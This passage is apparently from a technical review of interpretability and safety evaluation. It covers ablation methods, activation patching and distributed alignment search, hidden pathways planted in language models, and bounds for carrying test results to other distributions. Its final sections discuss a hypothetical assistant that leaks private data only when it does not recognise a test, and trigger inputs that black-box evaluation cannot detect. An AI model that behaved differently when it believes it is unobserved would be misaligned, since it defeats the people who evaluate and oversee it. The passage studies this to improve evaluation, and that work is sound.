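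Li and Janson argue that replacing a signal can do damage through deletion, which removes information about the current input, and through spoofing, which adds false or contradictory information. Spoofing occurs, for example, when a signal from a sentence about Carol reaches a network that is processing a sentence about Anna. They want to measure only the damage from deletion.

Zero replacement, mean replacement and resampling from the whole dataset all choose $a$ without looking at the current input. If $g(a)$ is the average damage done by a constant $a$, the damage under any such method is an average of $g(a)$ over the values it uses. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so

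$$g(a^*)\le \mathbb{E}_{a\sim r}\big[g(a)\big].$$

The best constant carries no information about the current input either, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond what it causes to spoofing. By this definition, spoofing accounts for half of the resampling error of 32 in the squaring example.

"Optimal ablation for interpretability" measured the damage from replacing single components of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero replacement, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean replacement. Spoofing, as the paper defines it, therefore accounts for most of the damage under the older methods. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to replacement with values from matched prompts that use different names. Its rank correlation with that method was 0.91, compared with 0.83 for resampling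 and mean replacement and 0.59 for zero replacement.

Li and Janson then searched for the best circuits under each method. With 1,000 connections, the divergence from the intact model was 88% lower under optimal ablation than under resampling, and 62% lower than under mean replacement. On the indirect-object task, automated searches under the older methods found circuits that were smaller than the one earlier researchers had found by hand and did 84% to 85% less damage. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size did only 29% less damage. Li and Janson take this smaller gap as support for their method because the hand-found circuits came from careful study, but the argument assumes that those circuits are roughly right.

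The inequality guarantees the lower damage, so the lower damage alone is not evidence for the method. The constant is also fitted to the task. If "Anna" were the right answer to 90% of the prompts, a fixed signal from outside the circuit could push the model towards "Anna" every time, and the resulting accuracy would be wrongly attributed to the circuit.

Optimal ablation also fails to detect module 2 in the three-module example, because zero replacement does almost no damage and the best constant can't do more damage than zero. This result correctly shows how well the network could do without module 2, but the causal scrubbing team wanted to know whether the network uses it.

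### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

A circuit's score matters most when researchers use it to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often choosing by score gives the wrong circuit, comparing circuits of the same size across 14 tasks. Four tasks used trained language models with published circuits for predicting indirect objects, the later year in a span of years (the "Greater-Than" task), argument names in Python documentation, and acronyms. The other ten used small artificial models with known mechanisms from the InterpBench benchmark.

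They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by how closely its output distribution matched the intact model's. To check the scores, they then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 new prompts. For Greater-Than, they counted how often the completed year was late enough. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better score did worse on this check.

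Geng and colleagues built the circuits for the first experiment themselves to avoid using search methods. They started from the known or published circuit and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with others chosen at random. The table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that the score misranked.

| Task | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
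| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten artificial models (range) | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

On Greater-Than, the score under zero replacement misranked more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the better-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on the yardstick. Under resampling, the average loss on that task was 1.2 points.

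The second experiment used circuits from four automated search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. On the four language-model tasks, the score under resampling misranked 20.6% of pairs from ACDC, 15.9% from EAP, 24.4% from EAP-IG and 13.2% from Edge-SP. Under zero replacement, the rates were between 38% and 44%. Two other scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, had similar overall error rates under resampling.

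Most errors under resampling were small. The median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost five points or more. On the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, each circuit produced 300 test answers (100 prompts, each with signals from three other inputs), so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for these counts, so some of the misrankings are probably sampling error. Under zero replacement, 506 of the 2,192 misranked pairs lost five points or more.

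Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The circuit's parts receive unusual signals from outside, and a circuit can score well because it copes better with those signals. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the second experiment that the score misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and scored both circuits again, trying up to 50 sets of connections. They counted a reversal only if the same set of connections corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

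Geng and colleagues reversed 96 of the 100 errors, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections, typically 17 connections, was enough. The rankings clearly depend on a few outside signals. The evidence that distortion caused the errors is weaker, because 50 attempts give many chances to flip a comparison between two circuits, and they ran no matched random controls. They also didn't report whether the same procedure would flip rankings that had been correct. If it did so just as easily, the 96 reversals would show only that the rankings are fragile.

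### A yardstick measured under resampling

A circuit can produce an answer only when something replaces the rest of the network, so the yardstick also requires a replacement. Geng and colleagues used resampling for the yardstick, whichever replacement they were testing. They acknowledge that a circuit can give the intact model's answers without using the model's mechanism, so the errors they report measure only behaviour.

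This choice gives resampling an advantage. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero replacement and resampling often rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is right. In the Tracr network, a circuit that includes the position connection would do better under zero replacement, while one that uses the space for something else could do better under resampling. Preferring the first circuit would count as an error against the yardstick, although each circuit is suited to its own test. If the yardstick had been measured under zero replacement, resampling might have had the higher error rate.

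The 13% to 24% disagreement among automatically found circuits has a different explanation. The score and the measure it was checked against both used resampling, so the disagreement must come from the different prompts and from what each one measures, not from a difference in replacement. A small change in the probabilities can alter the top answer when two answers are nearly tied, while a larger change elsewhere may leave it the same. The result is still a reason for caution when choosing a circuit by a small difference in score.

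The artificial models offer a partial check, because their mechanisms are known in advance. In one of them, zero replacement wrongly scored a randomly edited circuit above the known one in 72% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points. The rate was 1% under resampling and 0% under mean replacement. This is stronger evidence against zero replacement than the Greater-Than result, because the lower-scoring circuit was the model's actual mechanism. But the known circuit may leave out parts that only send a constant signal, and zero replacement deletes those signals. The circuit could therefore score low because those constants are missing, even though it describes the mechanism correctly.

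## Interventions that leave the natural range of activations

As with causal scrubbing, signals taken from real inputs can still combine into a state that no real input produces. This matters most when researchers replace a signal to add information rather than remove it. If they insert "Paris" into one part of a model and the model answers "Paris", they usually conclude that this part carries information about the city on ordinary inputs. That conclusion is wrong if the edit produced the answer through a route that ordinary inputs never use.

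### Activation patching and distributed alignment search

Activation patching, also called the interchange intervention, replaces the activation of one part of a network with an activation from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. The tester runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one part's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that part's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

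The effect of an intervention also depends on the state of the model's other parts. Suppose an output appears only when parts A and B are both active. Switching A on then produces the output only in runs where B is already on. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual patching estimate mixes a part's own effect with interactions of this kind. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, the estimate exaggerated the importance of some parts and missed others whose importance depended on interactions.

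A part's activation usually carries many concepts at once, so researchers often patch a single direction in it. Let $h_t$ be the activation in the target run, which the tester wants to change, $h_s$ the activation in the source run, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

$$\hat h = h_t + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_t)\,v.$$

It has the source's value along $v$ and the target's values in every direction at right angles to $v$.

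Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by gradient descent. The tester first decides which answer the model should give after a patch if $v$ carries the concept. For example, swapping the gender of a sentence's subject should change "he" to "she". DAS then adjusts $v$ so that patching along it produces that answer as often as possible. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of patches that produce the predicted answer.

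### How two natural states make an unnatural one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a two-dimensional example in which the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$, both on the disc's edge, gives $(r,r)$. This point is $\sqrt{r^2+r^2}\approx1.41r$ from the centre, so it lies outside the disc even though each coordinate is within its natural range. Grant and colleagues prove that every convex region except a box with sides parallel to the axes contains pairs of points that can be patched together into a point outside the region.

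They then measured three common methods on Llama-based language models: adding the average difference between two classes to an activation, rebuilding activations from a learned dictionary of features, and a version of DAS. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. The problem is therefore not specific to one technique, but each method was tested in only one setting, so the results give little indication of how large the departures usually are.

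### Harmless and harmful departures

Some departures from the natural range have no effect on later layers. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $u$ is a change for which $Wu=0$, then $W(h+u)=Wh$. The layer's output stays the same even though the changed activation may be far from any natural one. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless for claims about what the layer computes as a whole.

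They call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a route through the network that is inactive on natural inputs but can affect the output. In a small network they constructed, adding the average difference between classes A and B moves both natural B states into class A. One state changes class through a unit that natural A states also use, while the other does so only because of a third unit that no natural state of either class activates. A test that checked only the network's answers would count both changes as equally successful.

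The same edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended their network with a context signal that can switch the decision to a third class, C. The signal must exceed 1.25 to do this in an unedited state, but only 0.75 after the edit. A test that used only weak context signals would therefore miss this side effect.

Whether a departure from the natural range is harmful depends on the claim. The route an edit takes to change a model's answer matters when describing the model's ordinary mechanism, but may not matter when showing only that the edit can control the answer. Grant and colleagues had no principled way to identify harmful departures. They added a training penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones, and on a Llama-based model this reduced the departure without lowering interchange accuracy. They warn that a smaller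 departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

### The dormant-pathway dispute

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 how a search for directions can exploit an unused route through a network. In their smallest example, the network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is zero on every input.

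Patching from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. Patching $h_3$, the only hidden value that affects the output in ordinary runs, also gives 5. The misleading direction gets its information about $x$ from $h_1$ and changes the output through $h_2$, although the network itself never connects the two.

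They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in a block of neurons that earlier work had considered unimportant for the indirect-object task. DAS identified a direction there that seemed to encode which of the two names came first. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but only 13.5% once they had removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. Patching the entire block slightly strengthened the preference. Patching along a direction in the residual stream, the running state to which every layer adds, removed 140.7% of the preference, and 127.5% after the same correction. Values above 100% mean that the model prefers the wrong name on average. They recommended searching for directions in the residual stream and expected many other blocks to contain misleading directions.

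Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agreed that the geometry behind the effect would be common, but saw it as an ordinary fact about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also thought the evidence from real models was weak. The direction in GPT-2's neuron block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so each direction might have learned only to return the source's answer.

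Wu and colleagues also argued that the check could reject a correct direction. In the three-value network, they removed the unread component of $h_3$ and got an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on leaving the direction at its reduced length. Rescaling to length 1 gives an output of 5 for both the correct direction and the misleading one. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and so looks better than the correct one. The check therefore can't identify the correct direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

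### Planted pathways in four language models

To settle how well any check works, researchers need cases where they know which successes are genuine. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit reads the input $z$ of a layer after the point of intervention and computes

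$$a=\max(0,\;u\cdot z-b),$$

where $u$ is a fixed direction. They set $b$ just above the largest value of $u\cdot z$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is silent on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes $u\cdot z$ past $b$ switches the unit on, and the unit then pushes the model's output towards some answer.

In the benchmark's two tasks, the model had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including some in unmodified models. To classify each successful intervention, they repeated it with the planted units turned off. If the answer flipped, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

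Four kinds of pathway differed in how easy they should be to detect. One used new neurons, one drove a single existing neuron, and one spread its effect over 64 existing neurons. All three could push individual neurons outside their usual limits. The fourth spread its effect over 128 neurons, and Liu and Chen clipped each to its usual limits, so only the combination of their activations was unnatural.

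They first tested whether distance from natural activations at the point of intervention could identify the wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each distance measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation and distance from the local pattern of natural activations both scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Neither exceeded 0.62 on any task.

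A score below 0.5 means the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. If so, the reversal partly reflects how strong they made the pathways, and a weaker pathway might not produce it. But a tester would not know a real pathway's strength in advance, so distance from natural activations still could not serve as a safety check.

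Distance did better when the task was to detect any case, including failed interventions, in which the planted units supplied more than half of the model's preference for its answer. Nearest-neighbour distance then scored between 0.53 and 0.84. It can give some warning that an edit is disruptive, but it does not show which correct answers to distrust.

### A test of what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at the layers after the intervention:

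1. Record the usual limits of each later neuron in natural runs that give the same answer as the patched run.
2. Run the intervention again, forcing every later neuron to stay within those limits.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears.

If $m$ is the patched model's preference for its answer over the alternative, measured in logits, and $m'$ is the preference in the restricted run, the score is

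$$\text{HPC}=\frac{\max(0,\;m-m')}{\text{median preference in natural runs}}.$$

A departure from the natural range scores zero on the downstream test if it doesn't affect any later neuron. Liu and Chen compared this test with three distance measures in a small artificial network, setting each threshold to catch 90% of the harmful departures. At those thresholds, the distance measures also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless departures, while the downstream test flagged none of them.

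In the language models, the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the three easier kinds of pathway. These scores are best read as a check that the method works, since forcing neurons back within their limits comes close to switching such pathways off. The clipped pathways are much harder because every neuron is already within its limits. For these, Liu and Chen also tried a version that first moves the later activations onto the local pattern of natural ones. This version can detect unusual combinations of activations.

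| AUROC on clipped pathways | Distance from the local natural pattern | Limits on each neuron | Local pattern, then limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
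| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The second version helps in most rows, but it performs close to chance for pronouns in GPT-2 and Qwen. Liu and Chen describe clipped pathways as an open problem. The exact scores are also somewhat unstable. When they repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the downstream test's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

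### What optimisation finds

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on a model with planted pathways, DAS often selected those pathways. The table shows the share of DAS's successes in which the planted pathways contributed more than half of the model's preference for its answer.

| Model | Pronouns, three easier kinds | Pronouns, clipped | Verbs, three easier kinds | Verbs, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
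| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

Gradient descent favours whichever route changes the answer most easily. Liu and Chen consider the natural signal for verbs strong, and the DAS directions in GPT-2 mostly used it. For pronouns, the planted route was usually easier.

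They also prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which activations varied most. On GPT-2's pronoun task, DAS still succeeded in 12% to 26% of cases with the easier pathways, and the planted units dominated every success. A researcher without the labels could have taken this as evidence that the model stores gender in a second place.

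A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers helped when DAS could choose any direction. In matched GPT-2 runs on the pronoun task with the easier pathways, the penalty cut the share of successes dominated by the planted units from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS could not use the genuine direction, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but at least 92% of the rest still came through planted pathways.

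Optimising the direction $v$ changes the perturbation distribution. Even with the same prompt pairs, each choice of $v$ produces a different set of patched activations, and DAS keeps the $v$ that gives the predicted answer most often. A high score therefore shows that some direction can produce the answer, but does not show that the model normally uses that direction. Testing on new prompts protects against overfitting to the training pairs, but does not rule out a hidden pathway, which can work just as well on new prompts.

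The problem gets worse as the search becomes more flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced directions with arbitrary reversible transformations of the activations, and proved that under fairly weak assumptions these can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task with randomly initialised language models, which had not learned the task.

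### Hidden pathways in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect but not how often such pathways occur in real models, so Liu and Chen also ran the downstream test on the unmodified models. They looked for successful interventions whose effect fell by more than the size of a typical natural preference when they kept each later neuron within its usual range. For standard patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes did so for any combination of model and task.

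They then barred DAS from using the genuine direction and the direction along which activations varied most. None of the 2,232 successful searches in Pythia-6.9B met the criterion, probably because the model spreads the genuine signal over several directions, so DAS could still find some of it.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on verbs and 10 of 71 on pronouns met the criterion under the same restriction. These successes involved neurons that are active in ordinary runs, but the edit had pushed their activations beyond the usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may respond to the restriction in ways that inflate the score.

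The low rates elsewhere don't rule out every kind of wrong-mechanism success. With planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the easier kinds, but at most 2.6% for the clipped kind. It would almost always miss a real pathway made of ordinary neuron values in an unusual combination. The test also covers only neurons at the last position in the text, so it would miss pathways through attention or other positions.

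### Why closeness to natural data is not enough

An intervention can mislead even when it uses only directions that are active in ordinary runs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject to a normal English model, without connecting it to anything. The model already has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A search can combine the neuron with this direction, so that patching from "The man next to the counter" to "The woman next to the counter" changes "is" to "are". The model would then appear to choose the verb by the subject's gender.

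The model uses its singular-plural direction all the time, whereas the misleading direction in the three-value network depended on a value that was always zero in natural runs. The patched activation might even resemble the one that "The women" would produce, in which case a distance check would detect little. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such false features in pretrained models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using only linear transformations of the activations.

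Researchers still use closeness to natural activations to defend their results. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares patches at two neighbouring positions in the text. The patches shifted the activations by similar amounts, but only those at one position strongly affected the model's stated confidence. The paper concludes that unnatural activations cannot explain the effect. The comparison makes general disruption a less likely explanation, but an equal shift could still activate a hidden pathway at only one position. The paper's five different techniques provide better evidence, since a single hidden pathway is less likely to respond to all of them.

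The same assumption appears in software for inspecting reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a tool that flags patched activations by their Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The tool labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 at identifying wrong-mechanism successes. A tool that relies on it could flag a large edit that works through the model's own mechanism and miss a small one that works through a hidden pathway.

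## Principles for choosing the distribution

A model can pass every test on one distribution and fail on another, as the ten-word filter did when more words changed at once. Developers still have to make claims about inputs they haven't tested, such as next month's messages or an attacker's prompts. They can extend a result from one distribution to another, but only after bounding how much the two can differ.

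### Carrying a bound to another distribution

Let $Q$ be the distribution that the tester sampled, $P$ the one that the claim is about, and $A$ the event that the model fails. If $P$ gives no event more than $M$ times its probability under $Q$, then

$$P(A)\le M\,Q(A).$$

Another common limit uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any single event. If that distance is $\delta$, then

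$$P(A)\le Q(A)+\delta.$$

Both inequalities follow from the definitions because a failure is one of the events those definitions cover. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) also gives an equivalent definition of total variation distance. If we pair draws from $P$ with draws from $Q$ so that they match as often as possible, $\delta$ is the share of pairs that differ.

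If 3,000 independent draws from $Q$ produce no failures, then by the rule of three the failure rate under $Q$ is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. The corresponding upper bound on the failure rate under $P$ is 2% with $M=20$, or 5.1% using $\delta=0.05$ instead.

More testing reduces the first bound but barely affects the second. With $M=20$, 60,000 draws without a failure bring the bound for $P$ back down to 0.1%. With $\delta=0.05$, no amount of testing on $Q$ can bring the bound below 5%, because the part of $P$ that differs from $Q$ might consist entirely of failures. Total variation is therefore poorly suited to bounding rare failures. To support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, $\delta$ would have to be below one in a million, and checking that would take at least as many samples from $P$ as testing on $P$ directly.

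$M$ may be enormous or not exist. If a tester of the ten-word filter replaces one word at a time, two-word replacements have zero probability under $Q$, and no finite $M$ covers them. If the tester replaces each word with probability 0.1 and the claim is about replacing each with probability 0.5, then $M$ is $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, because changing all ten words becomes that much more likely. The total variation distance is 0.875, so the additive bound on the failure rate is 88.5%, while the true rate is 25%.

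A tester who knew that only words 3 and 7 matter could ignore the other eight. $M$ would then be $5\times5=25$, and the bound would be exactly 25%. A correct account of a model's mechanism can therefore make a test result apply more widely, but an incorrect account would give a false bound.

In practice, the size of the error depends on what changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough. In CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test set fell outside the assistant's scope. If nothing else differs, $M$ is only 2.9. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the precision of an unadjusted system (the share of its accepted answers that were right) fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the data to the new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

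Reweighting inputs doesn't help if the inputs stay the same but the right answers change, as when a company revises its refund policy. In *Available Guardrails*, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% after a 5% change of this kind, but cut coverage by about half. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system gave no answers at all. Monitoring was slow to detect such changes. With 2,000 checks, it detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

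A bound can also still hold when the distribution changes because it was met with a margin on the original one. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that limits omissions from medical summaries. Thresholds calibrated on one dataset kept the violation rate on another within the 15% target in 19 of 20 transfers, and the exception reached 15.5%. The thresholds had kept the violation rate well below the limit on the original data, and this margin absorbed much of the difference between datasets. These results are useful evidence about those datasets, but the formal guarantee does not cover any of the transfers.

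### Guarantees over a set of distributions

A tester can bound the average loss under every distribution close to the tested one instead of naming a single $P$. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance $W_c(P,Q)$. If $c(x',x)$ is the size of the change from input $x$ to $x'$, then $W_c(P,Q)$ is the smallest average change needed to turn draws from $Q$ into draws from $P$.

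With a budget $b$ for the average cost, and $\ell(x)$ for the loss on input $x$, the worst average loss is

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le b}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(x)\big]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma b+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(x')-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side applies a penalty $\gamma$ to each unit of change. An imagined adversary changes an input only when the extra loss outweighs the penalty. Any penalty gives a valid upper bound, and the smallest of these bounds equals the exact worst case.

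In the ten-word filter example, suppose $Q$ replaces one random word, so the tested failure rate is zero, and the budget is the average number of further words that someone can change per prompt. In one prompt out of five, $Q$ has already changed word 3 or word 7, and one more change causes a failure. A budget of 0.1 is enough to break half of these prompts, which gives a failure rate of 10%, and a budget of 0.2 gives 20%. The remaining prompts each need two changes to fail, so the rate reaches 100% at a budget of 1.8.

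Other methods define the set by a divergence such as Kullback-Leibler. A distribution within a finite Kullback-Leibler divergence of $Q$ can only make the inputs that $Q$ produces more or less common. Since $Q$ never replaces two words, the worst failure rate for the filter stays at zero, however large the set. Sinha and colleagues note that Wasserstein sets have the advantage that they can include inputs $Q$ never produces.

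The tester must also choose the size of the set of distributions, which the mathematics does not determine. If the failure rate on the tested distribution is 0.1%, the worst rate on any distribution within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.01 is 0.8%. The worst rate rises to 3.7% within a divergence of 0.1 and to 22% within a divergence of 1.

A developer could use past changes in real prompts to decide how much ordinary drift a guarantee should cover. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) sorts real prompts into 192 pairs of datasets and measures how much the two datasets in each pair differ and how much performance suffers. Such measurements would be a poor guide to how attackers will behave, or to what people will ask a model with new abilities.

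The Wasserstein guarantee also has practical limits. Sinha and colleagues can compute the worst changes efficiently only when the loss is smooth and the penalty for changing the data is high, which corresponds to small budgets. Finding the worst changes is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, a common component that outputs zero for negative inputs, so no efficient general method is known. Extending the certificate from a training sample to the whole population adds a term for sampling error, and they concede that this term may be too large for security-critical use.

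Recent work applies similar sets to language models, mostly for other purposes. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for instructions that work well under the worst reweighting of an evaluation set, and reports a gain of about 25 points on a debugging task under domain shift. *OTROPE* (2026) uses optimal transport, the theory behind Wasserstein distance, to evaluate models on a distribution other than the one that supplied the data. In its simulations, larger shifts required more labelled samples. Neither result bounds how often a model will do something dangerous.

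A simpler set consists of all mixtures of known groups. If the failure rate is at most $r$ in every group, it is at most $r$ in any mixture of them. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) compares this approach with an ordinary average, using a 5% limit on disagreement in accept-or-reject decisions and varying the share of "reject" cases from 5% to 50%. Under the averaged certificate, the worst of eleven models exceeded the limit at every share, with disagreement between 5.7% and 9.5%. With a separate certificate for each class, the worst model's disagreement stayed between 2.7% and 3.9%. The guarantee still assumes that cases within each class keep the same distribution.

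### One leak under different rules

These tools need a starting distribution and a limit on how far to move from it. Researchers have justified these choices in seven main ways: match real use, match what an attacker can do, match the counterfactual in the claim, assume as little as possible, do the least damage, take the worst case, or report several distributions.

A hypothetical case shows how far apart they can be. Suppose an assistant leaks a private address only when a message contains a certain four-word phrase and it does not treat the conversation as a test, and then only half the time. The phrase appears in one real message in 100,000, and the assistant treats 5% of real conversations as tests, whether or not the phrase appears.

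| Rule | What the tester tries | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Match real use | Real messages, in a setting that the model can't tell from real use | About 1 in 210,000 |
| Match real use | The same messages, in a setting that the model always recognises as a test | 0 |
| Match the attacker | Ten attempts by someone who knows the phrase | 99.8% chance of at least one leak |
| Match the counterfactual | Ordinary messages with the phrase added | 47.5%, compared with 0 without it |
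| Assume least | Four random words from a list of 10,000 | About $5\times10^{-17}$ |
| Damage least | The phrase replaced by whatever causes the fewest leaks | 0 |
| Worst case | Any message, in any setting | 50% |
| Worst case | Any message without the phrase | 0 |

A tester who reports several distributions would publish some of these rows. All the rates are correct, but most of them would mislead a reader who wants to know whether the assistant is safe. The example combines four features that make safety failures hard to measure: the leak is rare, it depends on a specific context, the model may recognise tests, and an attacker can exploit what earlier attempts reveal.

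### Real use and its blind spots

A distribution that matches real use gives the expected number of failures among ordinary users. If the assistant receives a million messages a day, the first row implies about five leaks a day. Deployment simulation is meant to approximate this distribution. A large enough sample will reveal even rare failures, and replaying several million messages would almost certainly produce some leaks.

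Specific contexts are harder because real use varies between users. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads but driven by a customer in a snowy region. If snow appears in 1% of test trips and in every trip this customer takes, $M$ is at least 100. A bound of 0.1% for the average trip then becomes 10% or more for this customer. A developer who publishes only the average hides this higher bound, even if the average is exactly right.

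Srivastava also proves a limit on what tests of this kind can reveal. Consider a safe model and an unsafe one that give the same answers except on certain trigger inputs. These make up a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and at least a share $\delta$ of real ones. Let $L$ be the difference between the average loss on trigger inputs and on other inputs. After $m$ independent test queries, any method of estimating the loss in real use has, for at least one of the two models, an expected error of at least

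$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With 1,000 queries, $\varepsilon=0.0001$, $\delta=0.5$ and $L=1$, the error is at least 11 percentage points.

A model that recognises tests is the extreme case. If the trigger is that a conversation doesn't look like a test, and every evaluation looks like one, then $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound stays at $\delta L/4$ however many queries the evaluator makes. The only remedies are to change the test so that $\varepsilon$ is no longer zero or use other evidence. The theorem assumes the evaluator sees only answers to test queries, so it doesn't apply to monitoring after release or inspecting the model's internals.

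### Attackers and hidden triggers

An attacker chooses $P$ after the developer finishes testing and can put all its probability on one input. If that input came up once in a million test draws, $M$ is a million. The developer therefore can't apply a failure rate from ordinary use to attacks, and has to describe the attacker's access, knowledge and budget instead.

A fixed set of attack prompts does not meet this requirement. Lamb and colleagues obtain a useful certificate for one collection of jailbreak attempts, but it doesn't cover different prompts written by an attacker who has read the collection.

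Tests with adaptive attackers come closer, though a failed attack still proves little. In the leak example, the result depends almost entirely on whether the attacker knows the phrase. An attacker who guesses four-word phrases at random has practically no chance, but one who finds the phrase in a leaked document will probably succeed within a few attempts.

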